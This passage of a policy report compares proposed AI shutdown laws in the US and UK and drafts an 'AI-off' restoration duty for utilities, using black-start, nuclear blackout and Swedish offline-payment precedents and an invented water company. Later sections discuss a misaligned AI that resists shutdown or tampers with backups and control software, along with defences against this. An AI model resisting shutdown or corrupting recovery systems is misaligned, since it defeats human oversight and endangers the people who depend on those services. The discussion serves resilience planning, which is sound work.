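The bill's closest treatment of dependence on AI is in a list of things the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. These include graduated responses, such as slowing a model down, disabling a capability or suspending the model, and moving an operation that depends on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version" of it. The Secretary must also consider the risk that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

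A Secretary could consider both points, act on neither, and still comply. Even a rule requiring a backup would bind the AI supplier, which can offer customers another model but cannot train a water company's staff to run the pumps by hand.

Customers who switch to an earlier version of a model still rely on AI, as did the users who moved from Fable 5 to another Anthropic model in June. The earlier version may be a good substitute if the fault appeared only in the latest one. But if both versions share the fault, or the government no longer trusts any of the company's models, customers would have to stop using the substitute too.

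Users would also have little say over an order. The supplier must tell them how the order might affect them, but the bill sets no minimum notice, so the warning could arrive after the model has stopped. Only the supplier may ask the Secretary to reconsider. It has 48 hours to do so, and the Secretary then has five days to decide, while the order stays in force. A hospital could therefore wait a week for the decision, with no right under the bill to explain how the shutdown was affecting its patients. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the request would fail automatically. The supplier could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill gives its customers no such right.

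Lieu's bill does not require shutdown drills. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI, and the Secretary could perhaps include testing in the binding rules, but the only check written into the bill comes after a real shutdown order. EOP-005-3, by contrast, requires black-start units to be tested every three years to show that they can start. Under the bill, a supplier could claim for years that its model had a working off switch before anyone outside the company saw it used.

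The bill went to committee when Lieu introduced it and does not appear to have advanced since.

### Britain's last-resort powers

British MPs debated a similar power in June 2026, as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their main technology suppliers. Labour MP Alex Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), or new clause 12 (NC12), would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down data centres, or the AI systems they run, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, including two Conservatives, a member of Plaid Cymru and an independent.

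The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, severe harm to human life on a large scale, or serious damage to national security.

NC12 would require data centre operators to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, provide a secure channel for the minister's instructions, and hold "regular emergency exercises". Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. Failure to comply would be a criminal offence. An operator could ask the High Court to cancel a requirement or award compensation, and the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving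 a direction.

NC12 is stronger than Lieu's bill in one respect, because its exercises would make data centres practise before an emergency. But the exercises' stated purpose is to ensure that operators can receive a direction safely and carry it out, so they would test shutdown and not restoration, which is what a black-start test checks. A data centre could pass by switching off its AI servers in ten minutes, even if the hospitals that use those servers took no part.

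Sobel told the Commons that inaction would cost far more than compliance. According to Hansard (2026), he expected a small initial investment at a handful of data centres, some of which already have the equipment. He gave the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a National Health Service supplier, as an example of what a computer failure can do. The attack disrupted more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and directly cost at least £32.7 million. He also cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for strong emergency powers.

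His cost estimate covers the switch but not the services that lose their AI when someone uses it. That second cost would affect whether a minister dared to give the order. If a dangerous AI has a probability p of causing harm H, and shutting it down would prevent the harm at a cost C in lost services, the shutdown is worthwhile only when

p > C / H

Suppose the harm would be £10 billion and the shutdown would cost £2 billion. The minister should wait until the probability of harm exceeds 20%. If hospitals and utilities had fallbacks that cut the cost to £500 million, the minister could act at 5%. Ministers won't have figures this precise, but they will know whether an order would close hospitals. NC12 does not require them to consider this, although it counts disruption to essential services as a catastrophe when AI causes it.

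Melanie Ward, another Labour MP, supported the clause. She said people must be able to switch off AI systems that act outside human control, "but currently we cannot". She also argued that a national kill switch would give Britain sovereign control over the most dangerous risks.

### What happened to the clause

Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for the bill, replied that it already allowed the government to direct a regulated company to act if a compromise of the company's systems, or the threat of one, created a national security risk. He gave the example of an order to "cease using and isolate an AI model".

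This power could apply to users of AI as well as its suppliers, because the bill regulates companies that provide essential services. A minister could order a water company to disconnect a model from its control room that same night, but the company would have had no specific duty to prepare for such an order. The government could perhaps also direct the company to prepare a fallback, but the power applies only once there is a national security risk, which would leave little time to train people.

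Sobel had already told the House that he would not push NC12 to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three amendments that MPs voted on, and NC12 is not among them. The bill passed the Commons the same day, 16 June.

Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron brought the idea back in the House of Lords, in an amendment included in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Their version extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale, so it would cover an AI provider as well as the owner of the building. Either could be fined for failing to maintain the equipment or hold the exercises, and the people responsible could face up to two years in prison. The exercises still test only whether the operator or provider can carry out a direction.

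Kidron also proposed "red lines" for some AI products. Suppliers would have to demonstrate, among other things, that a product was incapable of evading shutdown, and the government's AI Security Institute would have to approve it before release. Lieu's bill has no such test. The test would be hard to pass because a supplier can show that a model shut down whenever instructed during a trial, but cannot easily prove that it is incapable of evading shutdown.

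Another of Kidron's amendments would let the regulator bring a data centre of any electrical capacity under the bill if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. The regulator would consider how closely the site was connected to essential services. Those connections are a good reason to regulate the data centre, but also a reason to be careful about turning it off, because a shutdown could disrupt those services. The last-resort clause does at least let a minister order particular AI systems off instead of closing the whole site.

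The Lords committee met on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), and a further list of amendments appeared on 4 September. The last-resort powers were still a proposal at that point.

### The AI Emergency Button Act

The AI Emergency Button Act, a bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way to shut it down, but would let the company decide whether to use it. A News reports that Kennedy was worried about AI systems that improve themselves and, in the worst case, escape effective human control. He said he aimed to balance innovation and public safety.

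On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better first, and that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

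Paul's example also helps in thinking about users. If a company can switch off the model that checks prescriptions, a pharmacist needs another way to find out that two drugs are dangerous together. The bill places its duty on the company selling the model, and Kennedy's reported case for it doesn't address what the pharmacist would do. Leaving the choice to companies might reduce unnecessary shutdowns, but a company would also be deciding whether to cut off its own revenue.

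### Rules for the people who use AI

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment, but one section places a modest duty on companies that deploy AI in infrastructure. When a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical facility, the company that deploys it must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

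The enacted section does not require the company to be able to disable the AI or return the facility to human control. A careful company might include a manual fallback in its policy, but another could plan to wait for its supplier to restore the model. The section does not require a drill that would show how these plans differ in practice.

The rest of the Act could even make a state shutdown order harder to defend, because it requires restrictions on the private use of computing for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. An order against one dangerous model would probably meet that test more easily than an order to switch off all AI.

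Legislators in other states have also proposed right-to-compute bills. Bills with that title could differ in what they require of a power station, since a legislature could include a strict fallback duty, a weak one or none.

Official guidance goes further than any of these laws, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. They advised operators to keep people responsible for safety and to make sure the process an AI helps run can continue if the AI fails. They also warned that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

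Earlier that year, CISA and other American agencies had urged operators to practise running their equipment manually and to test their backups and standby systems routinely. The agencies were concerned about cyberattacks, but a crew that can run a treatment plant while its control network is disconnected has also done much of the preparation for losing AI, as long as its procedures don't rely on AI.

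British providers of essential services already have a broader legal duty. The rules that the new bill updates require them to manage risks to their computer systems and to prevent and minimise the effects of incidents. A regulator might reasonably ask a hospital how it would minimise the effect of losing an AI system. But the duty is general, so the hospital could answer that it had bought a second AI system.

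The Liberal Democrats proposed an amendment, new clause 11, that would have required operators of essential services and their important technology suppliers to test their systems regularly, record the results and any repairs, and show these records to the regulator on request. The amendment appears in the debate record published as Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs did not vote on it.

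This proposal came closest to a black-start test, because it would have put the duty on the company running the service. But the clause was about the security and resilience of the computer systems the service relies on. A water company could have shown that its AI system withstood a simulated attack without ever supplying water with the system off.

### Who must stop and who must carry on

The table compares the measures by what they ask of each company.

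| Measure | Who has the duty | What they must do | How it is tested | Must anyone be able to run a service without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Large AI suppliers | Be able to stop a model, and obey emergency orders | Government audit after an order | No, though the Secretary must consider backups |
| New clause 12 (Commons, not adopted) | Data centre operators | Be able to carry out a shutdown direction | Regular emergency exercises | No |
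| Last-resort powers (Lords, proposed) | Data centre operators and large AI providers | The same | The same | No |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US bill) | Sellers of advanced models | Build in a kill switch | No test reported | No such duty reported |
| Direction power in the British bill | Regulated companies, including users of AI | Stop using a model if directed | Not by regular drills | Not in advance |
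| New clause 11 (Commons, not adopted) | Essential services and their technology suppliers | Test the systems they rely on | Periodic tests, with records | Not explicitly |
| Right to Compute Act (Montana law) | Companies whose AI controls critical facilities | Write a risk management policy | No drill specified | No |
| CISA guidance on AI and manual operation | Infrastructure operators | Keep manual skills and fallbacks | Practice recommended | Advised, but not required |

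Four of the eight measures would require a supplier or data centre to be able to stop AI. The British direction power could bind a user, but Narayan's example was an order to stop using a model. Only the guidance deals directly with carrying on without AI, and it has no legal force. It is therefore fairly clear that the measures focus more on stopping AI than on operating without it, although they come from only two countries and some may change before they become law.

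Supporters of the shutdown bills can answer that an AI law should handle the urgent task of stopping a dangerous AI and leave continuity to each industry's rules. An electricity regulator knows more about substations than a legislator writing an AI bill. But this division works only if industry regulators address AI shutdowns in their rules, and EOP-005-3 still does not cover AI.

Starting with suppliers is also more practical. Few companies earn $500 million from large models, and a legislature can identify them. Thousands of utilities, hospitals and telephone companies use AI in different ways, often inside products they bought for another purpose, so writing one duty for all of them is much harder. The cost would also fall on organisations that did not create the danger, and their customers would probably pay much of it.

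### Doubts about the switch itself

Some critics question whether legislators have settled what a kill switch is for. The summary of *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The article grants that lawmakers, AI companies and the public have become worried about catastrophe. It cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

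The proposals differ on who could order a shutdown and when. Lieu's proposal would let a cabinet secretary order one after an incident. Sobel's would give the power to a minister who has reasonable grounds to believe there is a catastrophic risk, which could allow earlier action. Kennedy's would leave the decision to the company. For a utility trying to prepare, the amount of warning and the chances of appeal would therefore depend on where its supplier was and which bill became law.

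Foreign users are in a particularly weak position. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the American restrictions on Fable 5 to argue that another government's decision could derail Britain's plans for digital public services. MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a national strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Even if it had passed, it might have replaced an American AI model with a British one, which would protect a hospital from a US government order but leave it exposed to an order from the British government.

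In the same debate, several MPs used "kill switch" to mean a threat to infrastructure. Graeme Downie warned that a foreign manufacturer could remotely disable the small communication modules inside vehicles, cranes and parts of the energy grid. He cited the war in Ukraine, where an American company remotely locked tractors that Russian forces had stolen. Locking the tractors helped their owners in that case, but a hacker or a mistaken order could also stop a tractor that a farmer is using.

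An AI kill switch could fail its users in the same way. If 300 utilities used one model, an attacker who controlled its shutdown system could take the model away from all of them at once. Sobel's clause would require secure channels for the minister's instructions, which would reduce this danger but not remove it. A utility that could run without the model would be protected against both an attack and a genuine shutdown order.

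Matt Western, who chairs the joint parliamentary committee on national security strategy, proposed amendment 28. It would have stopped a company that manages other organisations' computer systems from serving so many customers in one sector that its failure would significantly disrupt the economy or daily life. The amendment did not go to a vote either. Its limit on customers was written for outsourced computer services, not AI models. If ten such companies each managed the systems of 30 utilities, and all ten used the same AI model, each company could stay within the limit while 300 utilities depended on that model.

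## A duty to restore without AI, clause by clause

None of the shutdown bills would require a utility to prove that it can run without AI. The black-start rules contain most of what such a duty would need, and the table below adapts them into clauses. These clauses are original to this report and have no legal status.

The nearest official guidance comes from Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025). It encouraged infrastructure operators to prepare to keep critical services running for three months with their vital control systems cut off from the internet and all other networks, and to rebuild those systems quickly and completely. In July 2026, CISA (2026) and other agencies joined the directorate in publishing a fuller guide to isolation, *CI Fortify* (2026).

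This guidance is voluntary and covers networks rather than AI. If a water company cut all its outside links, a model on a computer in its own pump house would keep running. An AI-off restoration duty would have to disable that model but could leave harmless links in place.

| Part of the black-start rules | Clause in an AI-off restoration duty |
|---|---|
| Blackstart Resource | Name the sites that can deliver a stated minimum service without AI, and the control path to each |
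| Cranking path | Write down the order in which sites and outside suppliers start, and what each one needs |
| Isolated start test | Run the designated sites every year for a set time with all AI disabled |
| End of the restoration plan | Reach the minimum service within a set number of hours, then sustain it for three months |
| Training | Count only people who have worked a full shift without AI in the past year |
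| 24-hour notice | Report any loss of capability within 24 hours, including one caused by a software update |
| Approval by the reliability coordinator | Submit the plan to a regulator, which compares it with the suppliers' plans |
| Payment for black-start service | Recover the cost through regulated prices or public funds, partly dependent on passing the annual run |

### Sites, control paths and restart order

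A Blackstart Resource must be able to start alone, and a plan must name it. Both conditions carry over to a duty to restore without AI. A pump with no software in it still depends on AI if a model controls when it runs, so the company would have to name the control path as well as the site. The control path is everything between the person who gives an instruction and the machine that carries it out, including telephones, networks and controllers.

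A company could technically meet this clause by designating sites that have never used AI and serve hardly anyone, such as an old well that supplies one village. A minimum number of sites would not prevent this, so the clause should specify a level of service, for example 100 litres of water a day for every resident, and let the company choose any sites that can provide it. A supplier's letter declaring a product free of AI is weak evidence because the supplier may define AI narrowly, so engineers should check the product themselves.

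The cranking path becomes a restart order, which lists each site and supplier and what each needs before it can start. The main difficulty is that the water company has no authority over many of its suppliers. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* binds only companies in the electricity industry, but a water company's restart order would also include telephone companies, chemical suppliers and fuel depots, and it cannot order any of them to prepare. It could write "telephone" beside a step and assume the line will work. A stricter clause would require each supplier to state in writing how long it can deliver without AI, and require the company to arrange a substitute for any supplier that refuses.

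Unlike a black start, an AI shutdown may begin with most of the machinery still running. Staff would then have to take over running pumps, possibly with little more warning than the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June. Suppose an AI scheduler lets the reservoirs run low overnight, with a refill scheduled before breakfast, and the shutdown order arrives at 5 am. The crew would start with half-empty reservoirs and rising demand. The plan therefore needs a sequence for changing over from AI control as well as one for restarting from nothing. The changeover should begin by bringing the system to a state that people can hold steady.

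### A timed run with AI off

The AI-off version of the isolated start is a timed run in which staff cut the links to remote models, disable the models on site, and operate the designated sites for a set period. Staff can turn the AI back on if the run goes badly, so a company could do this every year instead of every three years.

The run has to last longer than the company's stored water and existing forecasts would last. Grid rules let power station staff affirm that a unit could energise a bus. The clause should not include an equivalent, because a company might then just affirm that its operators could run the treatment works by hand.

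Even a real run proves little if the company chooses a mild night, calls in its best people and has the supplier's engineers on standby. The regulator could choose the date and give a few days' notice, or only 90 minutes for some runs.

Fining companies for failed runs would give managers a reason to arrange easy ones. It would be better to fine companies for skipping the run, hiding the result or leaving a fault unrepaired. If staff turned the AI back on because water quality was at risk, the company would have failed the run but would not have broken the rules.

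Unlike a black start, an AI shutdown has no technical end point, because the service may be steady while the AI is still off. The duty therefore needs to specify how soon the company must reach the minimum service and how long it must sustain it. The Australian target of three months is a reasonable starting point for that duration.

A company could meet both figures by averaging across districts, even if one district had no water. Separate targets for each district would prevent that, as Britain's regional targets do for electricity. The plan should also cover the return of AI. A returning model may behave differently, as Fable 5 did, so staff should run it alongside manual operation before relying on it again.

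### Staff, notice, approval and payment

The training rules for power station and field staff are too weak to copy, since two hours of training every two years would not keep anyone's judgement in practice. A company could buy an online course and declare its whole workforce trained. Counting people as trained only if they have worked a full shift without AI in the past year would be harder to fake. It would also give the regulator a headcount to compare with the number of sites in the plan.

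The 24-hour notice is worth keeping, but an update could add AI to a product without the company's knowledge. Purchase contracts would therefore have to require suppliers to announce such a change beforehand, and the company would have to check each update before installing it at a designated site. The company should also have to give notice when trained staff leave.

A reliability coordinator can see whether neighbouring restoration plans fit together. No equivalent body appears to do this for water, telephones, fuel and electricity combined. If each industry's regulator approved its own plans separately, a water company might count on having electricity at hour 6 while the power company planned to supply it at hour 12, so somebody has to compare the times across industries. Approval could also become clerical, with an official checking only that the plan has the required headings. Sending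 the approving engineer to watch a run would help prevent this.

The payment clause is harder to adapt. The grid operator pays for black-start service, but a water company that can run without AI mainly protects its own customers. Regulators could let the company recover the cost through water prices, and a hospital could receive public funds. A levy on AI suppliers would charge the companies that create the risk, although they would probably pass some of it on to their customers.

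If companies were paid for designation alone, they could collect the money just by listing sites. The regulator could withhold half until the sites passed a run. That would again give companies some incentive to arrange an easy run, which is another reason for the regulator to choose the date.

### An invented water company

This example uses an invented water company and invented figures. The company supplies 400,000 people from 40 sites: 4 treatment works, 24 pumping stations and 12 reservoirs. Of the 100 million litres it puts into its pipes each day, 20 million leak and customers use 80 million, or 200 litres per resident including business use. A supplier runs an AI model that forecasts demand and sends pump schedules directly to the company's SCADA system. Nobody has yet separated the model from the SCADA system, so the company's only fallback is manual operation. It has 90 people trained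 to run a site by hand.

If each site needs two people on each of three shifts, 40 sites need

40 × 2 × 3 = 240 people

With 90 people, the company can staff 90/6, or 15 sites, if nobody takes a day off.

The joint guide begins with vital systems and critical customers, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), a summary for water utilities. So for its 15 sites, the company chooses its two largest treatment works and 13 pumping stations, starting with those that supply hospitals. The reservoirs have no pumps, so employees trained only to read a gauge can visit them in turn. Similarly, one electricity company in FERC's 2017 study planned to keep skilled staff at a few base substations around the clock and send people out from each on set inspection routes.

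The two works normally produce 70 million litres a day. The company expects to produce 80% of that, or 56 million litres, by hand. The 13 pumping stations supply 320,000 people, and leaks in their districts lose 16 million litres a day. The remaining 40 million litres would give each person 125 litres a day, including business use, compared with the usual 200. The company would have to restrict heavy users so that households had enough for drinking, cooking, washing and toilets.

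The other 80,000 people live on higher ground that the water would no longer reach, so they would depend on tankers. Giving each of them 10 litres a day would take 80 deliveries by a 10,000-litre tanker. This water would come from the same works, so everyone else's share would fall by 2.5 litres a day.

The company could not keep this up for three months, because its staff need rest days. At 42 hours a week each, it takes four people to fill one post around the clock, so 90 people can fill 22 posts, or two at each of 11 sites. If the company gave up four pumping stations that serve 20,000 people each, piped water would reach only 240,000 people and the tankers would have to make 160 deliveries a day. The company would need 120 trained people to keep all 15 sites going. A plan that listed 15 sites and 90 people would probably fail within weeks, even though it would look complete.

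Keeping SCADA running may be much cheaper. If engineers could separate the scheduler from SCADA and show that the rest of the system contained no AI, a few operators in the control room could run all 40 sites, scheduling the pumps from last week's demand. The company would pay more for electricity during the shutdown, but few customers would notice. A good duty would let the company comply this way, although manual operation would still be useful if anyone suspected that the AI had tampered with SCADA.

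### What the water company should record

The test would need careful measurement because stored water can make up for a shortage at first. In the districts with piped water, customers and leaks normally take 80 million litres a day, while the two works would produce 56 million. If customers did not cut back, the reservoirs would lose 24 million litres a day, or 1 million an hour. Starting with 40 million litres, they would last 40 hours. The company could therefore supply every customer throughout a 24-hour run, using a plan that would fail on the second day.

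The pass mark should depend on the sites' output and the reservoir levels. Staff could keep the other 25 sites on standby and bring them in if a reservoir fell too low.

EOP-005-3 requires a record of each black-start test that gives the unit's name, the test's date and duration, the time the unit took to start and any requirement missed. The water company would need to record more detail than this.

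| What to record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Each AI link and model that staff disabled, and how they confirmed it | AI that kept running unnoticed |
| Time from the order until each site was under manual control | Crews that arrive after the AI has stopped |
| Number of attempts to start each pump | Equipment that rarely starts the first time |
| Hourly output, pressure and reservoir levels | A shortage hidden by stored water |
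| Chlorine readings and the time of each sample | Dosing mistakes |
| Hours worked and operating errors | A rota that people cannot sustain |
| Each time someone turned an AI tool back on, and why | Dependencies missing from the plan |
| Each fault, the person responsible for repairing it and the date of the repeat test | Faults left until the next annual run |

The company should also keep its old test results. Under EOP-005-3, a generator operator normally has to keep results only for the current set of test requirements and the previous one. A longer record could show that crews took 20 minutes longer to reach their sites each year as experienced people retired.

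### The nuclear station blackout rule

American nuclear power plants have had a comparable duty since 1988. A station blackout is the loss of all alternating current at a plant, both from the grid and from its own emergency generators. The rule, *Loss of all alternating current power* in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.63), applies to plants with light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. Each plant must be able to keep its reactor core cool through a station blackout of a specified length and then recover.

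The specified time depends on how many backup sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose grid power and how long that power would probably take to return. The owner proposes a time and justifies it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether it is adequate.

An owner that relies on an alternate power source must test how long the source takes to start and connect. If the test shows that it can supply the shutdown equipment within 10 minutes, the owner does not need a separate analysis of how the plant would cope. An AI-off duty could similarly let a utility skip much of the paperwork if its AI-free controls took over within 10 minutes in a real run.

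The factors that determine the specified time would be harder to transfer. Engineers have decades of records on how often plants lose grid power and for how long, but very few cases of losing AI like the suspension of Fable 5. A regulator could not calculate from so few cases how long a water company should be able to manage without AI, and would have to choose a figure by judgment.

The NRC's 2003 *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule* compared the rule's results with what the agency had expected. Every plant could cope with a blackout for four or eight hours, and 108 had written procedures and trained their staff. Only 11 of 78 plants surveyed before the rule had a formal programme for keeping their emergency diesel generators reliable, but afterwards they all did.

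The estimated average frequency of core damage caused by a station blackout fell from 4.2 to 1.0 per 100,000 reactor-years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means one such accident in 1,000 years instead of one in about 240. These figures come from risk models because such accidents are too rare to observe directly. Some of the improvements were cheap. At the Monticello plant in Minnesota, a procedure for disconnecting unneeded equipment from the batteries reduced the total estimated frequency of core damage by 17%.

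The evaluation also found weaknesses that an AI-off duty could easily repeat. Some alternate power sources depended on the supplies they were meant to replace. At two plants, the owners' reliability figures differed considerably from figures based on longer test runs and unplanned starts, which suggested that routine tests might be missing the main causes of failure in real use. The NRC recommended that new rules include numerical objectives so that people could later judge whether the rules had worked.

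The rule cost about $187 million, three times the expected $61.5 million. Additional power supplies, which the NRC had not expected owners to buy, made up 75% of the industry's cost. Owners apparently considered them worthwhile because they made the plants more flexible to operate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a critic of the industry, says in *Dark and Dangerous* that the NRC needed more than a decade to overcome companies' objections to the rule.

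### Sweden's offline card payments

Sweden has prepared for the loss of the data links behind card payments. Its central bank, the Riksbank, is legally responsible for ensuring that people can pay during a crisis. The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets the goal that, by 1 July 2026, people should be able to buy food, pharmacy products and fuel by card during a disruption of up to seven days.

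Normally, the shop's terminal contacts the bank to approve a payment. When it cannot, the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the chip approves the payment if

s + p ≤ L

where s is the amount already spent offline since the last online approval, p is the price and L is the card's offline limit. That limit should cover at least a week of a household's essential purchases. The card networks agreed to aim for a ceiling of at least 2,000 kronor (roughly €200) on each payment that a shop can accept at the bank's risk. The terminal stores the payment and sends it when the connection returns.

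The scheme started on time. Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) lists seven card issuers, both Visa and Mastercard, and four companies that process payments for shops. The scheme covers most adults' cards from those issuers but not contactless payments. It does not yet include Swish, a popular Swedish phone payment service, though Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) calls an offline version a priority. Shops still need electricity. Swissinfo's *Offline card payments soon to be possible in Switzerland*, on a similar Swiss plan for the end of 2027, notes that card readers must have mains power, a battery or a generator.

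Unlike the nuclear rule, the Swedish scheme rests on an agreement in which the parties "shall strive to" take the necessary steps. There appears to be no published report on how it performed in a real Swedish outage. Press.lv's *Будут ли работать офлайн-платежи в кризисной ситуации* offers some evidence from Latvia, describing a live test of a similar system at the ordinary and self-service tills of one Riga supermarket. The test gave the bank and the shop practice, but it could not show whether thousands of shops would cope on the same day.

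The definition of minimum service is the most useful part to copy. It specifies the goods, the duration, the amounts and who bears the loss if a customer cannot pay. The chip's decision also follows a fixed rule that needs no AI.

However, the fallback might not start in an AI shutdown, because the terminal has to try the bank before it uses the chip's rule. If a bank relied on an AI model to screen payments for fraud and had to switch it off, its computers might still respond to the terminal and refuse every payment, so the chip's rule would never apply. An AI-off duty would therefore have to specify what the bank's computers should do without the model, such as approving small payments for essential goods up to a similar limit.

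### The hardest objections

A blackout usually ends within days, but a government might have to keep AI off for months. Nuclear regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Being able to cope without power for four or eight hours came to look inadequate after March 2011, when a tsunami left several reactors at Fukushima, Japan, without power. A year later, according to Power Magazine, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare to manage indefinitely without their installed alternating-current sources. The permanent rule, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires plans for getting outside help and equipment to keep the fuel cool for as long as necessary.

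An AI-off duty could similarly begin with the company's own resources and then bring in outside help. But one nuclear plant can borrow equipment from places that still have power, whereas in a national AI shutdown every water company might want the same contractors.

A long shutdown at least gives companies time to train people. Suppose the invented water company could train ten people a week. After 13 weeks it would have 220, enough to run 27 sites with each person working 42 hours a week. After 23 weeks it would have 320, enough for all 40 sites. The three-month duty could therefore cover the period when the company was least prepared, provided it had kept enough experienced staff to teach the others.

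The most serious objection is that, unlike a storm, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might work against the recovery. It might resist being switched off, or might have altered the backups months earlier.

Cybersecurity agencies already ask operators to plan for attackers inside their networks. CISA wants operators to assume that outside connections will be unreliable and that attackers have some access to their control systems, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Joint Guidance*, from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-NZ, adds that isolating a compromised system lets staff rebuild it safely.

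The duty could require companies to keep clean copies of their control software where no networked computer can change them, and to keep the restart sequence on paper. People should write that sequence, or at least walk through every step on site, in case an AI that helped draft it left something out.

These precautions work fairly well against an AI that gained access recently, because the clean copies would be older than the tampering. They are much weaker if the AI has helped write the software for years, since every usable copy might contain the same hidden fault. Equipment with no software, such as a hand-operated valve or a simple diesel pump, gives better protection, so a water company should keep some even if a verified SCADA system would be cheaper for most shutdowns. Though these measures would not force the AI to stop, they would let the authorities keep trying to stop it without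 cutting off the water.

Another objection is that nobody can switch off AI at every water company on the same day for a test, so tests may never reveal weaknesses that the companies share. The station blackout rule had a related gap. As the NRC later acknowledged, the rule assumed that only one reactor at a site with several would suffer a station blackout. At Fukushima, several reactors suffered one at the same time.

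Regulators can find some shared weaknesses without any test, by adding up the outside help that companies' plans rely on. If ten water companies each plan to borrow 20 people from the same contractor, which employs 60, only three companies can have them. The regulator could then test a few neighbouring companies together with their telephone company and chemical supplier. Some effects would remain untested, such as what happens to the telephone network when the whole country starts giving instructions by voice.

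The duty would also cost money every year and give up some of AI's benefits. Companies would have to employ people whom automation could replace, delay some software updates and reject designs that nobody could run by hand. Suppose the invented water company spent £1.5 million a year on 30 extra employees and £500,000 on practice, inspections and spare equipment. That is £5 for each resident. If a long AI shutdown would cost the area £60 million without a fallback and £20 million with one, the duty would save £40 million each time. It would pay for itself if the chance of such a shutdown was above

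2 / 40 = 5% a year

Many managers would think the risk of losing all AI was lower than that. But the same fallback would help after a cyberattack, a supplier's bankruptcy or another export order, so they should count those risks too. If the company separated its scheduler from SCADA and no longer needed the extra employees, the annual cost would fall to £500,000 and the break-even chance to 1.25%. Even if the actual cost were three times the estimate, as it was in the nuclear case, the break-even chance would be 3.75%.

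The calculation also leaves out a benefit to people far outside a water company's area. If enough utilities can run without AI, a government can order a dangerous AI system shut down sooner, which makes those people safer. A company that considered only its own customers would spend too little, which is a good reason to make the duty compulsory and pay for part of it with public money.
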